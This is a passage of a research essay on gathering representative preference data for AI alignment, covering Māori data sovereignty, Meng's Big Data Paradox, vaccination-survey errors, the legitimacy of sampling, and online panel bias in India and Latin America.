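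For most of that time Mozilla released everything under Creative Commons' CC0, which let anyone use the recordings for any purpose without credit or payment. Contributors could decide whether to record but had no say over what happened to their recordings afterwards. Mozilla says contributors spent eight years asking for changes, including other licences.

In response, Mozilla set up the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where dataset owners choose the terms for their data. According to a May 2026 Mozilla Foundation release, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets there, and owners could approve or refuse each request for access. The platform was also preparing to let owners charge a fee, which they would keep in full, while buyers would pay Mozilla a further 5%. Existing Common Voice datasets keep their CC0 terms, though since October 2025 developers have needed an account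 to download them.

The new platform gives control to whoever uploads a dataset, which may be a university or a company. A community gains only if the uploader lets it decide, as Wanzare's team did. A seller may also care more about the price than about how the data is used.

### Language data and value data

All four projects collected speech and the text that goes with it. None asked contributors how an AI system should behave, which would require a different kind of sample. A speech recogniser needs recordings of a range of voices and accents, and it doesn't matter much that the contributors volunteered, as long as together they cover how people speak. To estimate how many Māori want an assistant to refuse questions about somebody's ancestry, a researcher needs a sample whose opinions resemble those of Māori in general.

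Te Hiku's competition would be a poor sample for that purpose. Members of dance troupes and canoe teams are probably more involved in Māori cultural life than most Māori, and may be stricter about who should use the language. The average contributor read about 80 phrases, but one woman read 4,000. Her extra recordings are welcome in a speech collection, but in a preference dataset, answering that many more questions would give her about 50 times the influence of an average participant unless the developer capped or weighted her answers.

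Some data show both how people use a language and what they value. In Aya, a project run by the AI company Cohere, volunteers wrote and corrected example requests and answers in 65 languages. Someone who writes an example answer about caring for an elderly parent provides good Swahili or Tamil text and also an opinion about what children owe their parents.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has come closer to collecting opinions about AI with local participation. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* (Boy, 2025) draws on what UNDP's innovation labs learned from people in 16 countries, including young social media users in Bangladesh and shop owners in Ecuador. In Trinidad and Tobago, a lab surveyed 211 people in six places. 46% said they would trust AI with decisions that could affect human lives, and 42% said they wouldn't. Even a simple random sample of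 that size has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the survey can't show which opinion is more common. Boy calls the findings signals and says they don't represent any country.

The UNDP work wasn't governed by communities either. A UN agency ran the labs and reported what people said. The questions were mostly about trust in AI and hopes for it, so the answers are of little help in deciding which of two responses an assistant should give.

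Some Māori have instead written their own rules. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on data, led development of a specification that sets 80 mandatory requirements for AI developers, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). The specification divides Māori data into three classes. Developers may use *noa* data freely, but must consult the data's guardians before using *tapu* data. *Rāhui* data are too sacred for any AI system and must stay offline. These rules express values about AI more directly than most survey answers do, and a developer can check a system against them. But experts developed them over years, and they don't show how many Māori agree.

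A community that collected preference data could also improve the questions. Outsiders can easily offer responses that are too alike, a mistake Zhang and colleagues warned of. For a request about a stranger's family tree, they might write four accurate answers of different lengths. But Māori widely regard genealogy as sacred, and many would prefer the assistant to send the person asking to the family.

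### Who speaks for a community

Critics ask who is entitled to make these decisions. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi in the far north, but its competition was open to Māori groups from anywhere. People at a few workshops chose DhoNam's licence on behalf of 5 million Dholuo speakers, many of whom might prefer a free translation app to a benefit-sharing agreement.

Māori also disagree among themselves. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), Taiuru argued that discussions of data sovereignty had ignored traditional Māori ideas of property and relied on European ones. He proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, a young Māori author on AI, wants young people included where Māori make decisions about AI, which suggests they don't have enough of a say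 now.

The problem is more serious for value data than for speech. Suppose the elders of a community decide that an assistant shouldn't discuss contraception with unmarried women. A company that accepts their authority would refuse to answer the schoolgirl in Lagos from the previous section, if she belonged to that community. A national survey or a user sample might at least include someone like her.

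Supporters can reply that outsiders also decide on behalf of others, usually with a weaker claim to do so. Most Māori record a tribal affiliation in the census, and iwi have leaders and institutions that their members can challenge, whereas survey respondents can't vote out the company that commissioned the survey. Keegan also wants separate language models for separate iwi, so that smaller groups don't have to accept larger ones' decisions. These replies work well for Māori but are weaker for people who share a language and have no common institutions. Even among Māori, most no longer live with their iwi, so leaders may hear mainly from those who stayed.

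The CARE principles do not rule out careful sampling, however. An iwi with a membership register could draw 1,000 members at random, including those who have moved to Auckland or Sydney, ask them its own questions, and keep the answers. The register would be a better sampling frame than an outside company could obtain. Such a survey would give the community control over the data and show its leaders where members disagree with them. It seems the most promising way to combine community governance with a representative sample.

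### Whether volunteers are worse than a panel

Te Hiku's volunteers chose to take part, as members of an online panel do, so community collection does not eliminate self-selection. Supporters claim that community collection reaches people who would turn outsiders away. Duncan, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Kaitiakitanga*, present Te Hiku's 300 hours as evidence that such work succeeds when an Indigenous organisation leads it.

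The evidence is suggestive, but nobody ran the same competition with a foreign company in charge, and the prize must have helped. A direct test would be cheap. A developer could randomly split a community's membership list in half, have a local organisation invite one half, and invite the other half itself. It could then ask both halves the same questions and compare who answers and what they say.

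### Comparing communities, and reaching them all

If each community writes its own questions, a developer can't easily compare the answers. One community might find that 70% of its members want an assistant to refer religious questions to an elder, and another that 55% want it to quote scripture. The two figures may reflect the same opinion or very different ones. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study addressed this problem by agreeing on a shared core of questions, and communities could do the same while keeping the rest of their questions private. Many would see no need to, since they want tools that suit them and have no interest in being ranked against other communities.

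A developer with one global model does need comparisons, and it must also reach many communities. Carroll and colleagues cite more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures. If an agreement with each took one employee a month, the work would take over 400 years of staff time. Standard licences and a shared platform like Mozilla's would shorten that, but they would also reduce the personal contact that NOODL's creators wanted.

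### Licences that keep a language out

The objection that most worries people who build language tools is that strict licences can harm the speakers they are meant to protect. Suppose one team publishes 40,000 sentences in an African language under a share-alike licence, which requires any combined dataset to carry the same terms, including permission for commercial use. Another team publishes 30,000 under a licence that forbids commercial use. Nobody may then publish the two sets as one dataset. *Open but Incompatible* (Van Gassen, 2026) describes this conflict. It also finds that a ban on altered copies rules out tokenisation, which cuts text into pieces a language model can read, so some teams may have blocked the use they intended.

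A Ugandan told researchers who ran a 2026 survey of young adults that AI "barely knows the spellings" of Luganda, according to an article on allAfrica. New Zealand's Human Rights Commission supports Māori control of Māori data, but one of its advisers also warns that communities may be absent from the data that models learn from, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*.

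Advocates answer that communities mostly want to share on fair terms, and that a company willing to pay or help can usually have the data. They also doubt that open release gives speakers a good product. Jones said that the big companies' tools pronounced te reo badly because no proficient speakers had worked on them (Scoop, 2024). Chatbots now write te reo fluently, but in the standard form that schools teach, and Potaka-Dewes fears that this will wear away the differences between dialects.

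Withholding data gives a community little bargaining power if companies have already scraped its language from the web, but more if the material exists nowhere else, as with Katipa's recordings or an archive on servers that the community controls. Te Pā Tūwatawata, a Māori-owned storage network, encrypts each group's files so that only that group can open them, according to RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026).

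People's considered judgements about AI responses are also hard to scrape, so a community might expect to have more power over value data than over its language. But a company can bypass the community's leaders by paying individual members to answer the same questions on an online panel. New Zealand's Privacy Act would probably not prevent this because, as Kukutai notes, it doesn't recognise collective privacy.

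## The case that no practical sample can represent the world

National surveys, online comparisons, pooled samples and most community surveys use some people's answers to stand for other people's. Sceptics object to this on statistical or political grounds. The statistical objection is that people who take part differ from people who don't, and recruiting more participants doesn't fix this. The political objection is that even a perfect sample would have no authority, because the people it represents didn't choose its members to speak for them. Someone can accept one objection and reject the other.

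### What a million volunteers are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any survey average is the product of three numbers. In a population of N people, n take part, so the share taking part is f = n ÷ N. Let R be 1 for each person who takes part and 0 for everyone else. Let G be 1 for a person who would say yes to the question and 0 for one who would say no. The survey result is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. The true figure is the average of G. Subtracting one from the other gives:

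error = (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) ÷ f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G. It equals the correlation between taking part and the opinion, written ρ, times the standard deviations of R and G. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here σ, the standard deviation of G, measures the spread of opinion. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if the population splits evenly. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

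A simple random sample of m people has a standard error of about σ ÷ √m. Setting that equal to the error above and solving for m gives:

effective sample size ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Unlike the usual formula, this one also counts bias, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out.

Suppose a company recruits a million volunteers from a world of 8 billion people who are evenly split on some question, so f is 1/8,000. Suppose also that ρ is 0.0005, which most researchers would treat as zero.

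Error: 0.0005 × √7,999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Effective sample size: (1 ÷ 7,999) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 500

The million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 500 people drawn at random. The company would report that 52.2% of the world says yes, with a margin of error of 0.1 points, when the true figure is 50%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

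A small difference in volunteering rates is enough to produce that correlation. Of every 100,000 people who would say yes, 13.1 volunteer, compared with 11.9 of every 100,000 who would say no. If the company recruits a second million people in the same way, their answers will lean the same way, and all two million will still be about as accurate as a random sample of 500.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Researchers need the true answer from another source, such as an election result. Meng used the 2016 US presidential election to check a large online survey that drew most of its respondents from YouGov's opt-in panel. Before any weighting, the correlation between taking part and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample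 of 400 people.

The problem persisted in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares a later round of the survey with the results in each state. In the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the estimate of Trump's vote missed by more than ten standard errors. In Vermont and Wyoming, where the samples were small, it was within the usual two. Small samples have wider margins of error, so these estimates weren't necessarily closer to the actual vote.

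### The vaccination surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted how many adults had received a first dose of vaccine. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared that count with three online surveys that ran from January to May 2021.

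| Survey | Answers per round | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 | Invitations to a random selection of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | Texts and emails to random households whose contact details the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 | A panel that Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

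Both big surveys overestimated vaccination. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10% in the CDC's count, which are too small to explain a 17-point gap.

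Facebook randomly selected people only from among its own users, who then chose whether to answer. Even after weighting, the sample had nearly 20 points too few people without a college degree. But education doesn't explain the whole error, because the Census Bureau weighted its answers by education and race and its estimate was still off by more than ten points. Ipsos's recruitment seems to have mattered more than its weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of its answers by age and gender alone, the estimate was 2 points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high. But being small didn't guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure.

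In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that their Facebook survey overestimated vaccination, but reply that they built it to detect changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. A researcher would have needed a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to rank the 50 states by vaccination as well as the survey did on 27 March, on or near its worst date. Bradley and colleagues answer that the bias wasn't steady, since the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

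In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on the Indian version of the Facebook survey and got a worse result. The survey's median error was 39 points, so a typical week's 25,000 answers were about as accurate as a random sample of two people. Even after weighting, 74% of respondents had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults. But the survey estimated the change from one week to the next about as well as a random sample of 1,900 people would have.

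A developer could therefore use a biased panel to see whether opinion within one country is shifting. Comparing countries is much riskier. Yang and colleagues found a median error of 16 points in the United States and 39 in India, though in different months. If the two errors had occurred in the same month, the survey would have misjudged the gap between the countries by 23 points.

No equivalent of the CDC's count exists for opinions about AI. No government records, for example, how many people want a chatbot to speak of God to the bereaved. A developer can add questions for which the population figures are known, such as phone ownership, and measure the sample's error. A large error would show that the sample is unrepresentative, but a small one wouldn't show that it accurately reflects views on religion.

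### Random selection and refusals

Supporters of probability surveys have a good answer to much of this. If a firm selects people at random and they all answer, taking part has nothing to do with opinion. For a population of 8 billion, ρ is then typically around 0.00001, about a fiftieth of the figure for the million volunteers. Meng shows that population size then cancels out of the error, so a random sample of 1,000 people can represent India about as well as Malta.

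Refusals restore some of the correlation. In the invented country they made the result 7 points too high, so the firm's 1,300 interviews were only about as accurate as a random sample of 50 people with no refusals.

Still, refusals usually do less harm than relying on volunteers. The error follows the same formula as coverage error, here 35% of people missing times a gap of 20 points, or 7 points. A volunteer sample misses nearly the whole population, so the same gap would give an error of about 20 points. The advantage over volunteers shrinks as refusals rise, and it almost disappears at Pew's 3% response rate in the United States.

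The vaccination tests gave mixed results. In the United States, Axios-Ipsos came within about 4 points with a panel that began as a random sample. In India, a phone survey that also selected people at random missed by a median of 16 points, compared with 39 for the Facebook survey.

The statistical argument is very strong against volunteer samples but much weaker against random ones. The accuracy of a random sample of 500 people is enough to tell a 70–30 majority from an even split, and many choices about an assistant's behaviour need no more precision than that. An error of 39 points, however, could turn a minority into a large majority.

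### Resemblance and authority

The political argument applies even to a perfect random sample of humanity. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that the word "representative" has several meanings. Statisticians often use it for a sample that matches a population. In politics, a representative is someone who stands for others, and theorists have long argued about whether that person needs to resemble them.

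A member of parliament may be older and richer than her voters. She can act for them because they elected her to do so, and she answers to them because they can vote her out. A survey respondent in Dhaka may have the same age, income and neighbourhood as a tenant who receives an AI-written eviction letter. But the tenant never asked the respondent to judge such letters on her behalf, won't learn what the respondent said and can't replace her.

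*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a stricter test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which decision-makers must give information, face debate about it, and face a judgement that has consequences. OpenAI met the first condition by publishing the results of its exercise and its reasons for rejecting two popular proposals. But participants had no forum in which to challenge the company and no way to impose consequences. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that democratic legitimacy includes the power to revoke consent, so the public must be able to raise problems after a system is in use. A survey that ends before release does not give people that power.

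Authority matters here because people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that a company therefore can't justify its assistant's rules by showing that they are correct. Supporters of democratic methods hope to justify the rules by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for this is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion, but that somebody still has to show that an AI's rules can coerce its users at all. A user who dislikes one assistant can often switch to another. People affected by an assistant they don't use can't, so the demand that its rules have authority seems strongest in their case.

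### Critics of participation in AI

Companies and public bodies often describe consultations as participation. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Rating responses for £9 an hour is work, and OpenAI's exercise was consultation. Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship in which people help decide whether to build a system at all. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2022) also warn that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, and suggest asking who mainly benefits from each project.

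In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed how developers of general-purpose models collect public input. They conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much communities can shape a model meant for nearly everyone. Companies have little incentive to share control, and people reason best about situations they know. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity.

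One of their examples is Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on rules for a model and propose their own. The developers kept the rules that most people supported and dropped the contested ones, such as those on whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. This left the company to decide the questions on which it most needs to know what the public thinks.

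Pandey and Saxena (2026) think better record-keeping won't solve the problem. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, they studied 22 documents about three American cases: a tool that scores families for child-welfare risk in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit, and Oakland's law on surveillance technology. They argue that agencies keep the input that fits their forms, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and lose the demands that would constrain them most, such as demands not to use the system. In Detroit, a fully documented process changed nothing. Oakland did better, but people who campaigned for its law saw the exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

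Three cases chosen to show different failures can't establish how common the problem is, and findings about public agencies may not apply to AI companies. But the criticism fits preference comparisons. A participant who sees four versions of an eviction letter can pick the kindest one, but she can't say that no machine should write it unless the developer adds that option.

Other recent critics object to the claim that a model reflects public preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that these are in practice "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample", and that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms anyway. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who participates at which stage, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the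 outcome. Even *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which describes a way to train models on panels chosen by lottery to match the population, acknowledges that matching demographics doesn't amount to democratic legitimacy.

### Informing a decision without a mandate

Defenders of sampling can accept nearly all of this and still want the survey. A health ministry makes better decisions when it surveys patients, even though it doesn't claim that they voted for its policy. An AI company has to give its assistant some default behaviour, and without a sample it would rely on the guesses of its staff, whom the public didn't choose either. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers whether AI-run methods of finding out what people want should inform political decisions or bind them, and gives reasons against letting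 these methods replace voting, including the need for informed consent and equal control.

This reply works as long as the company describes its survey honestly, but companies are tempted to present such surveys as mandates. OpenAI called its grant programme for projects of this kind "Democratic Inputs to AI", although it kept the final decision. A company could help by publishing, before it collects any answers, which decisions the survey could change and what results would change them. It could still refuse to follow the results, but outsiders could judge it by what it had published.

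Steingrüber and Baum also distinguish how values are put into a model from who supplies them. Developers can train a model on human ratings or on a written list of rules, and in either case the values could come from experts or the public. In principle, an elected body could therefore commission a sample, decide what to do with the results and answer to voters for that decision.

### What sceptics could do instead

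Suresh and colleagues would move most participation away from the general model. For example, hospitals, patient groups and health workers would govern shared data and rules for medical tools, and each clinic would decide with its patients whether to use one. People would then be discussing harms they know and could refuse the tool. But a general chatbot also answers people outside any such setting. Someone whose mother has just died may open the app, and the developer must already have decided how it will respond.

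Regional models would avoid a single answer for the world, but each region would still need a way to learn what its people want. A model for India would have to serve well over a billion people, and Zhang and colleagues found sizeable minorities far from the middle in all five countries they surveyed, including India.

A developer could instead offer several defaults in one model and let users choose, for instance between a religious and a secular reply. But if a landlord used the model to write an eviction letter, the tenant would be affected by a setting that the landlord chose.

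National regulation comes closest to meeting the political objection, since voters elect a parliament and can remove it. But many people live under governments they can't vote out. Rules from such a government would have no more public mandate than a company's rules, and the government could use them to stop an assistant from discussing the government's record.

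## How far online panels in lower-income countries differ from the population

Most tests of online panels come from the United States and Western Europe, and a company whose panel is accurate there can have an inaccurate one elsewhere. In autumn 2015, three political scientists bought samples of about 1,000 people in the United States and in India from the same company. Among Americans who had voted in 2012, 57% said they had chosen Barack Obama, compared with 58% in a national face-to-face survey. Among Indians who had voted in 2014, 74% said they had chosen the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the more right-wing of the country's two main parties, compared with 32% in a national face-to-face survey.

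Such a test needs a benchmark, which Pew Research Center defines as a "ground-truth" measure for judging how accurate a survey is. Where no census or vote count covers a question, researchers use a large face-to-face survey. These surveys also have errors, but rarely as large as 42 points.

### Three ways of recruiting people in India

The researchers were Boas, Christenson and Glick (2018), in *Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*. They recruited about 1,000 Indians in each of three ways:

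- adverts on Facebook, with a raffle for an iPad as the reward
- Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay
- an opt-in online panel from the survey company Qualtrics, which gathers its respondents from other firms

They compared the results mainly with India's National Election Study of 2014, a face-to-face survey of a probability sample.

| | Face-to-face survey | Facebook | Mechanical Turk | Qualtrics |
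|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 53% | 76% | 67% | 77% |
| Married | 85% | 19% | 56% | 52% |
| Lower caste | 70% | 24% | 56% | 43% |
| Voted BJP, among voters | 32% | 63% | 61% | 74% |
| Voted BJP, after weighting | 32% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| Cost per completed survey | – | About $1.40 | $0.43 | $5.87 |

All three samples were also far better educated than the country's population. The average respondent's education was between a bachelor's and a master's degree, compared with between primary and middle school in the face-to-face survey. Typical household income was 10,000 to 20,000 rupees a month, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 rupees nationally.

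Boas and colleagues weighted each sample by region, age and sex, which made some results worse. The lower-caste share fell from 24% to 16% in the Facebook sample, from 56% to 28% on Mechanical Turk and from 43% to 30% in the Qualtrics panel. Weighting increased the share of women and older people, and the older women who could answer an English survey online in 2015 probably came from more privileged families than the young men. Weights for education and caste might have helped, but the researchers didn't test them.

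This could skew a preference dataset. Suppose a student asks an assistant whether it is fair that Indian universities reserve places for lower castes, and one response defends the policy while another criticises it. If 80% of lower-caste people and 30% of everyone else prefer the defence, then 65% of the population would prefer it, but only 42% of the Facebook sample would. A model trained on the sample's choices would lean towards the criticism.

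Part of the BJP gap may come from faulty memory, since the online survey ran about 18 months after the election and people sometimes wrongly recall voting for the winner. But online respondents also placed themselves further to the right on a ten-point scale, with sample averages of 5.7 to 6.4 compared with 5.0 in the World Values Survey, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Boas and colleagues think higher incomes are the likely reason.

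The questionnaire was in English, which alone excludes most Indians. The study is therefore a good guide to PRISM and OpenAI's exercise, which both required English, but a weaker guide to the Community Alignment survey, which offered Hindi. The study is also more than ten years old, and many more Indians now have a smartphone. But in the Indian Facebook survey that Yang and colleagues examined, which ran during the pandemic, respondents were still about six times as likely as other adults to have been to college.

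Phones seem to widen a sample's geographical reach. On Mechanical Turk, 47% of the Indian respondents lived in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, which has 6% of the population, and only 1% lived in Uttar Pradesh, which has 17%. The Facebook sample was spread across the states about as well as a national probability sample, and 43% of its respondents answered on a phone, compared with 4 to 7% in the other two online samples. Boas and colleagues had no benchmark for urban and rural residence, so they couldn't tell how many villagers were missing.

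### Reading the question

A panel can also differ from the population in how carefully people read. Boas and colleagues asked respondents to name the country's most serious problem, but hid in the text an instruction to ignore the question and choose a blank option. In India, 67% of the Mechanical Turk workers, 32% of the Facebook respondents and 25% of the Qualtrics panel followed the instruction. In the United States, the figures were 93%, 66% and 40%. Weaker English and less experience of online surveys probably explain the difference between the countries.

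This matters more for AI preferences than for most surveys, because comparing four long responses takes more attention than naming a problem. If 70% of people prefer response B to response A, but three in four respondents haven't read them and choose at random, B wins only 55% of the time. The developer would conclude that people in that country have no strong preference. (Some people who miss a hidden instruction still read the responses, so the real loss is probably smaller.)

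### Commercial panels in Latin America

Brazil, Chile and Mexico are richer than India and more of their people are online, so panels there should match the population more closely. In *Online Surveys in Latin America*, Castorena, Lupu and colleagues (2023) tested this with nine surveys in six countries, each with between 1,206 and 3,721 respondents. They ran the surveys in 2020 and 2021 through one of the region's largest panel companies. For every trait, they found the most common answer in a benchmark, either the census or a national household survey, and compared the share of people who gave it there with the share in the panel sample. In Brazil, for example, 71% of people in the benchmark owned their home outright, compared with 47% of the panel sample, an error of 24 points.

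The average error was just under 9 points, nearly twice what earlier researchers had found for opt-in samples in the United States, and in one survey it reached about 15. A few of the errors are probably exaggerated. The panel's employment figures were 20 points below the benchmark in Brazil and 9 below it in Mexico, but the benchmark dated from 2017 and the survey ran in March and April 2020, as the pandemic closed workplaces.

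The panels differed most from the population in education. The table shows the most common level of education in each country's census and the share of the 2021 panel sample with that level. The data are from the online appendix by Castorena and colleagues.

| | Most common level | Census | Panel | Panel after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Secondary | 37% | 32% | 63% |
| Brazil | Primary | 48% | 8% | 13% |
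| Chile | Secondary | 46% | 26% | 65% |
| Colombia | None or primary | 43% | 1% | 3% |
| Mexico | Secondary | 47% | 16% | 69% |
| Peru | Secondary | 44% | 15% | 54% |

Brazil's census dated from 2010, and Brazilians have become more educated since, so the true gap there is smaller than 40 points. Colombia's dated from 2018, so the age of the census explains very little of its gap.

The last column is odd because education was one of the traits the researchers weighted by. Most likely, the samples had too few people with little schooling to weight separately, so the researchers grouped them with people who had secondary schooling. People with secondary schooling would then have represented everyone below university level, which would explain why the weighted samples have too many of them and still almost nobody with less schooling. Across all nine surveys, weighting made no significant difference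 to the average error.

Lack of internet access can't be the main cause. About 70% of Colombians were online in 2020. Even if all of the other 30% had no more than primary schooling, about 18% of those online would also need to have that little schooling for the national share to reach 43%. In the panel, only 0.7% did. The company had therefore missed nearly all of the less educated Colombians who were online. Castorena and colleagues suggest this is because panel companies mainly serve consumer businesses, which want to hear from people with money to spend.

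The panels did not over-represent the biggest cities. Bogotá has 17% of Colombia's people but supplied 8% of the sample, and Buenos Aires was under-represented by 17 percentage points in one Argentine survey and by 3 in the other. In Lima and São Paulo, the panel was within about 2 points of the census. Region is a poor proxy for urban residence, because a respondent outside Bogotá may well live in another city. Hadfield's index for Global Dialogues is the closest to a direct measure in the AI literature, and its score dropped sharply when he split countries into urban and rural areas.

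Panels also change from year to year. In Mexico, secondary schooling was the highest level for 53% of the 2020 sample but only 16% of the 2021 sample. In Brazil, the share with only primary schooling fell from 18% to 8%. The company may have changed its methods, but it wouldn't tell its clients how it draws samples. The researchers checked the websites of 43 panel companies, and only six gave any information about their sampling. Changes this large weaken the case for using a biased panel to follow trends.

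### Choosing panel members more carefully

If the panel company's own selection method is poor, a researcher can choose whom to invite. Castorena and colleagues did this in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico with sample matching. They drew a target sample of about 1,200 adults at random from each country's census records. For each adult, they searched the whole panel for the most similar member, who had to have the same sex, age group and capital or non-capital residence, and be as similar as possible in schooling, work and household. They invited that member, sent up to two reminders in a week, and invited the next most similar member if they got no answer.

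Matching reduced the average error on the household questions from 8.7 to 7.2 points but made almost no difference on the census traits. In Brazil, the share of respondents with only primary schooling rose from 18% to 23%, compared with 48% in the census. Fieldwork took six weeks, compared with one or two for the company's usual method, and the researchers stopped before filling every place because some kinds of people never replied.

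Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in Brazil and India through a panel company that matched respondents by education, among other traits. The Latin American results are a reason to ask how fine its education categories were, since a quota for "secondary school or less" can be filled without including anyone who left school at eleven.

### What weighting does

Suppose that 70% of a country's adults didn't finish secondary school, and that they make up 10% of an opt-in panel sample of 1,000. The other 30% of adults fill the remaining 900 places. To match the population, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample:

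Less schooling: 70% ÷ 10% = a weight of 7

More schooling: 30% ÷ 90% = a weight of 0.33

Sum of weights: 100 × 7 + 900 × 0.33 = 1,000

Sum of squared weights: 100 × 7² + 900 × 0.33² = 5,000

Effective sample size: 1,000² ÷ 5,000 = 200

The margin of error rises from about 3 points to about 7, because most of the result now depends on 100 people. Real panels can be worse. The 2021 Colombian sample had 3,238 people, of whom about 22 had primary schooling or less. Weighting those 22 to represent the 43% of the country with that level of schooling would give each a weight of about 63 and reduce the effective sample size to about 118.

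The loss of precision from weighting can be calculated from the weights. A larger problem can't be detected in the panel data, because people who are online may hold different views from offline people with the same schooling. Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should give medical advice without sending the person to a clinic. Only a fifth of people with less schooling are online, and 60% of them approve, compared with 40% of those offline. Suppose also that everyone with more schooling is online, and 70% of them approve.

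True figure for people with less schooling: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

True national figure: 0.7 × 44% + 0.3 × 70% = 51.8%

Panel result before weighting: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 70% = 69%

Panel result after weighting: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% = 63%

Weighting removes about 6 points of a 17-point error and leaves the estimate about 11 points too high. The remaining error is coverage error. Offline people make up 56% of adults (0.7 × 0.8) and differ by 20 points from online people with the same schooling, which produces an error of 11.2 points (0.56 × 20). As in the invented country, weights can't remove this error because nobody in the sample is offline.

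If online and offline people with the same schooling gave the same answers, that 20-point gap would disappear and the weighted estimate would be right on average. The choice between a cheap panel and an expensive survey therefore depends on how much these two groups' answers differ, which an online panel can't measure.

### Where the pools run out

In some countries a developer can't recruit enough people to weight the sample. Agarwal and colleagues trained models on PLURAL, their survey-based preference data, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They planned to have people in each country judge the results, but found too few workers on Prolific in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Most Malaysians are online, so the shortage there is due more to where Prolific has recruited than to internet access.

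Agarwal and colleagues used only another language model to evaluate the Malaysian and Zimbabwean models. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people took part in the evaluation, mostly young and disproportionately male. To reduce the bias from this sample, the researchers asked which response was more typical of values "commonly held" in the country, instead of which one the participant preferred. This helps if young men know what older people and women value. But their beliefs about other people's values may be out of date or stereotyped, and the researchers accept that the question doesn't remove the bias.

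An online pool can also be too small for its country. On Mechanical Turk, Boas and colleagues collected nearly 1,000 American responses in four hours but needed more than six weeks to collect as many from India. The Latin American panels were large, ranging from 152,000 members in Peru to 405,000 in Chile, but some had no members in the lowest education group.

These studies include only one African country, Zimbabwe, and have no data from it. Castorena and colleagues expect panels to have larger errors in countries poorer than the six they tested, all of which are relatively well connected to the internet. Those poorer countries would include most of Africa. A developer should treat an error of 9 points as optimistic there until someone has compared a local panel with a good benchmark.

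### Panel samples in published averages

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth edition of the polling company's yearly AI Monitor, covers 32 countries and reports most results as averages across them. If its samples in the poorer countries are skewed as the Latin American panels were, the skew affects all of these averages.

One of its own findings illustrates the effect. Among workers, 70% of those with higher incomes said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 60% on middle incomes and 54% on low incomes. Suppose these figures hold in a country where 20% of workers have higher incomes, 30% middle and 50% low. Then 59% of all workers would say AI had saved them time. A panel with 50% higher-income and 20% low-income workers would give about 64%. That five-point error is modest, and weighting by income would remove it. But the low-income workers behind the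 54% may have better internet access than most low-income workers, and the figure for the others could be much lower.

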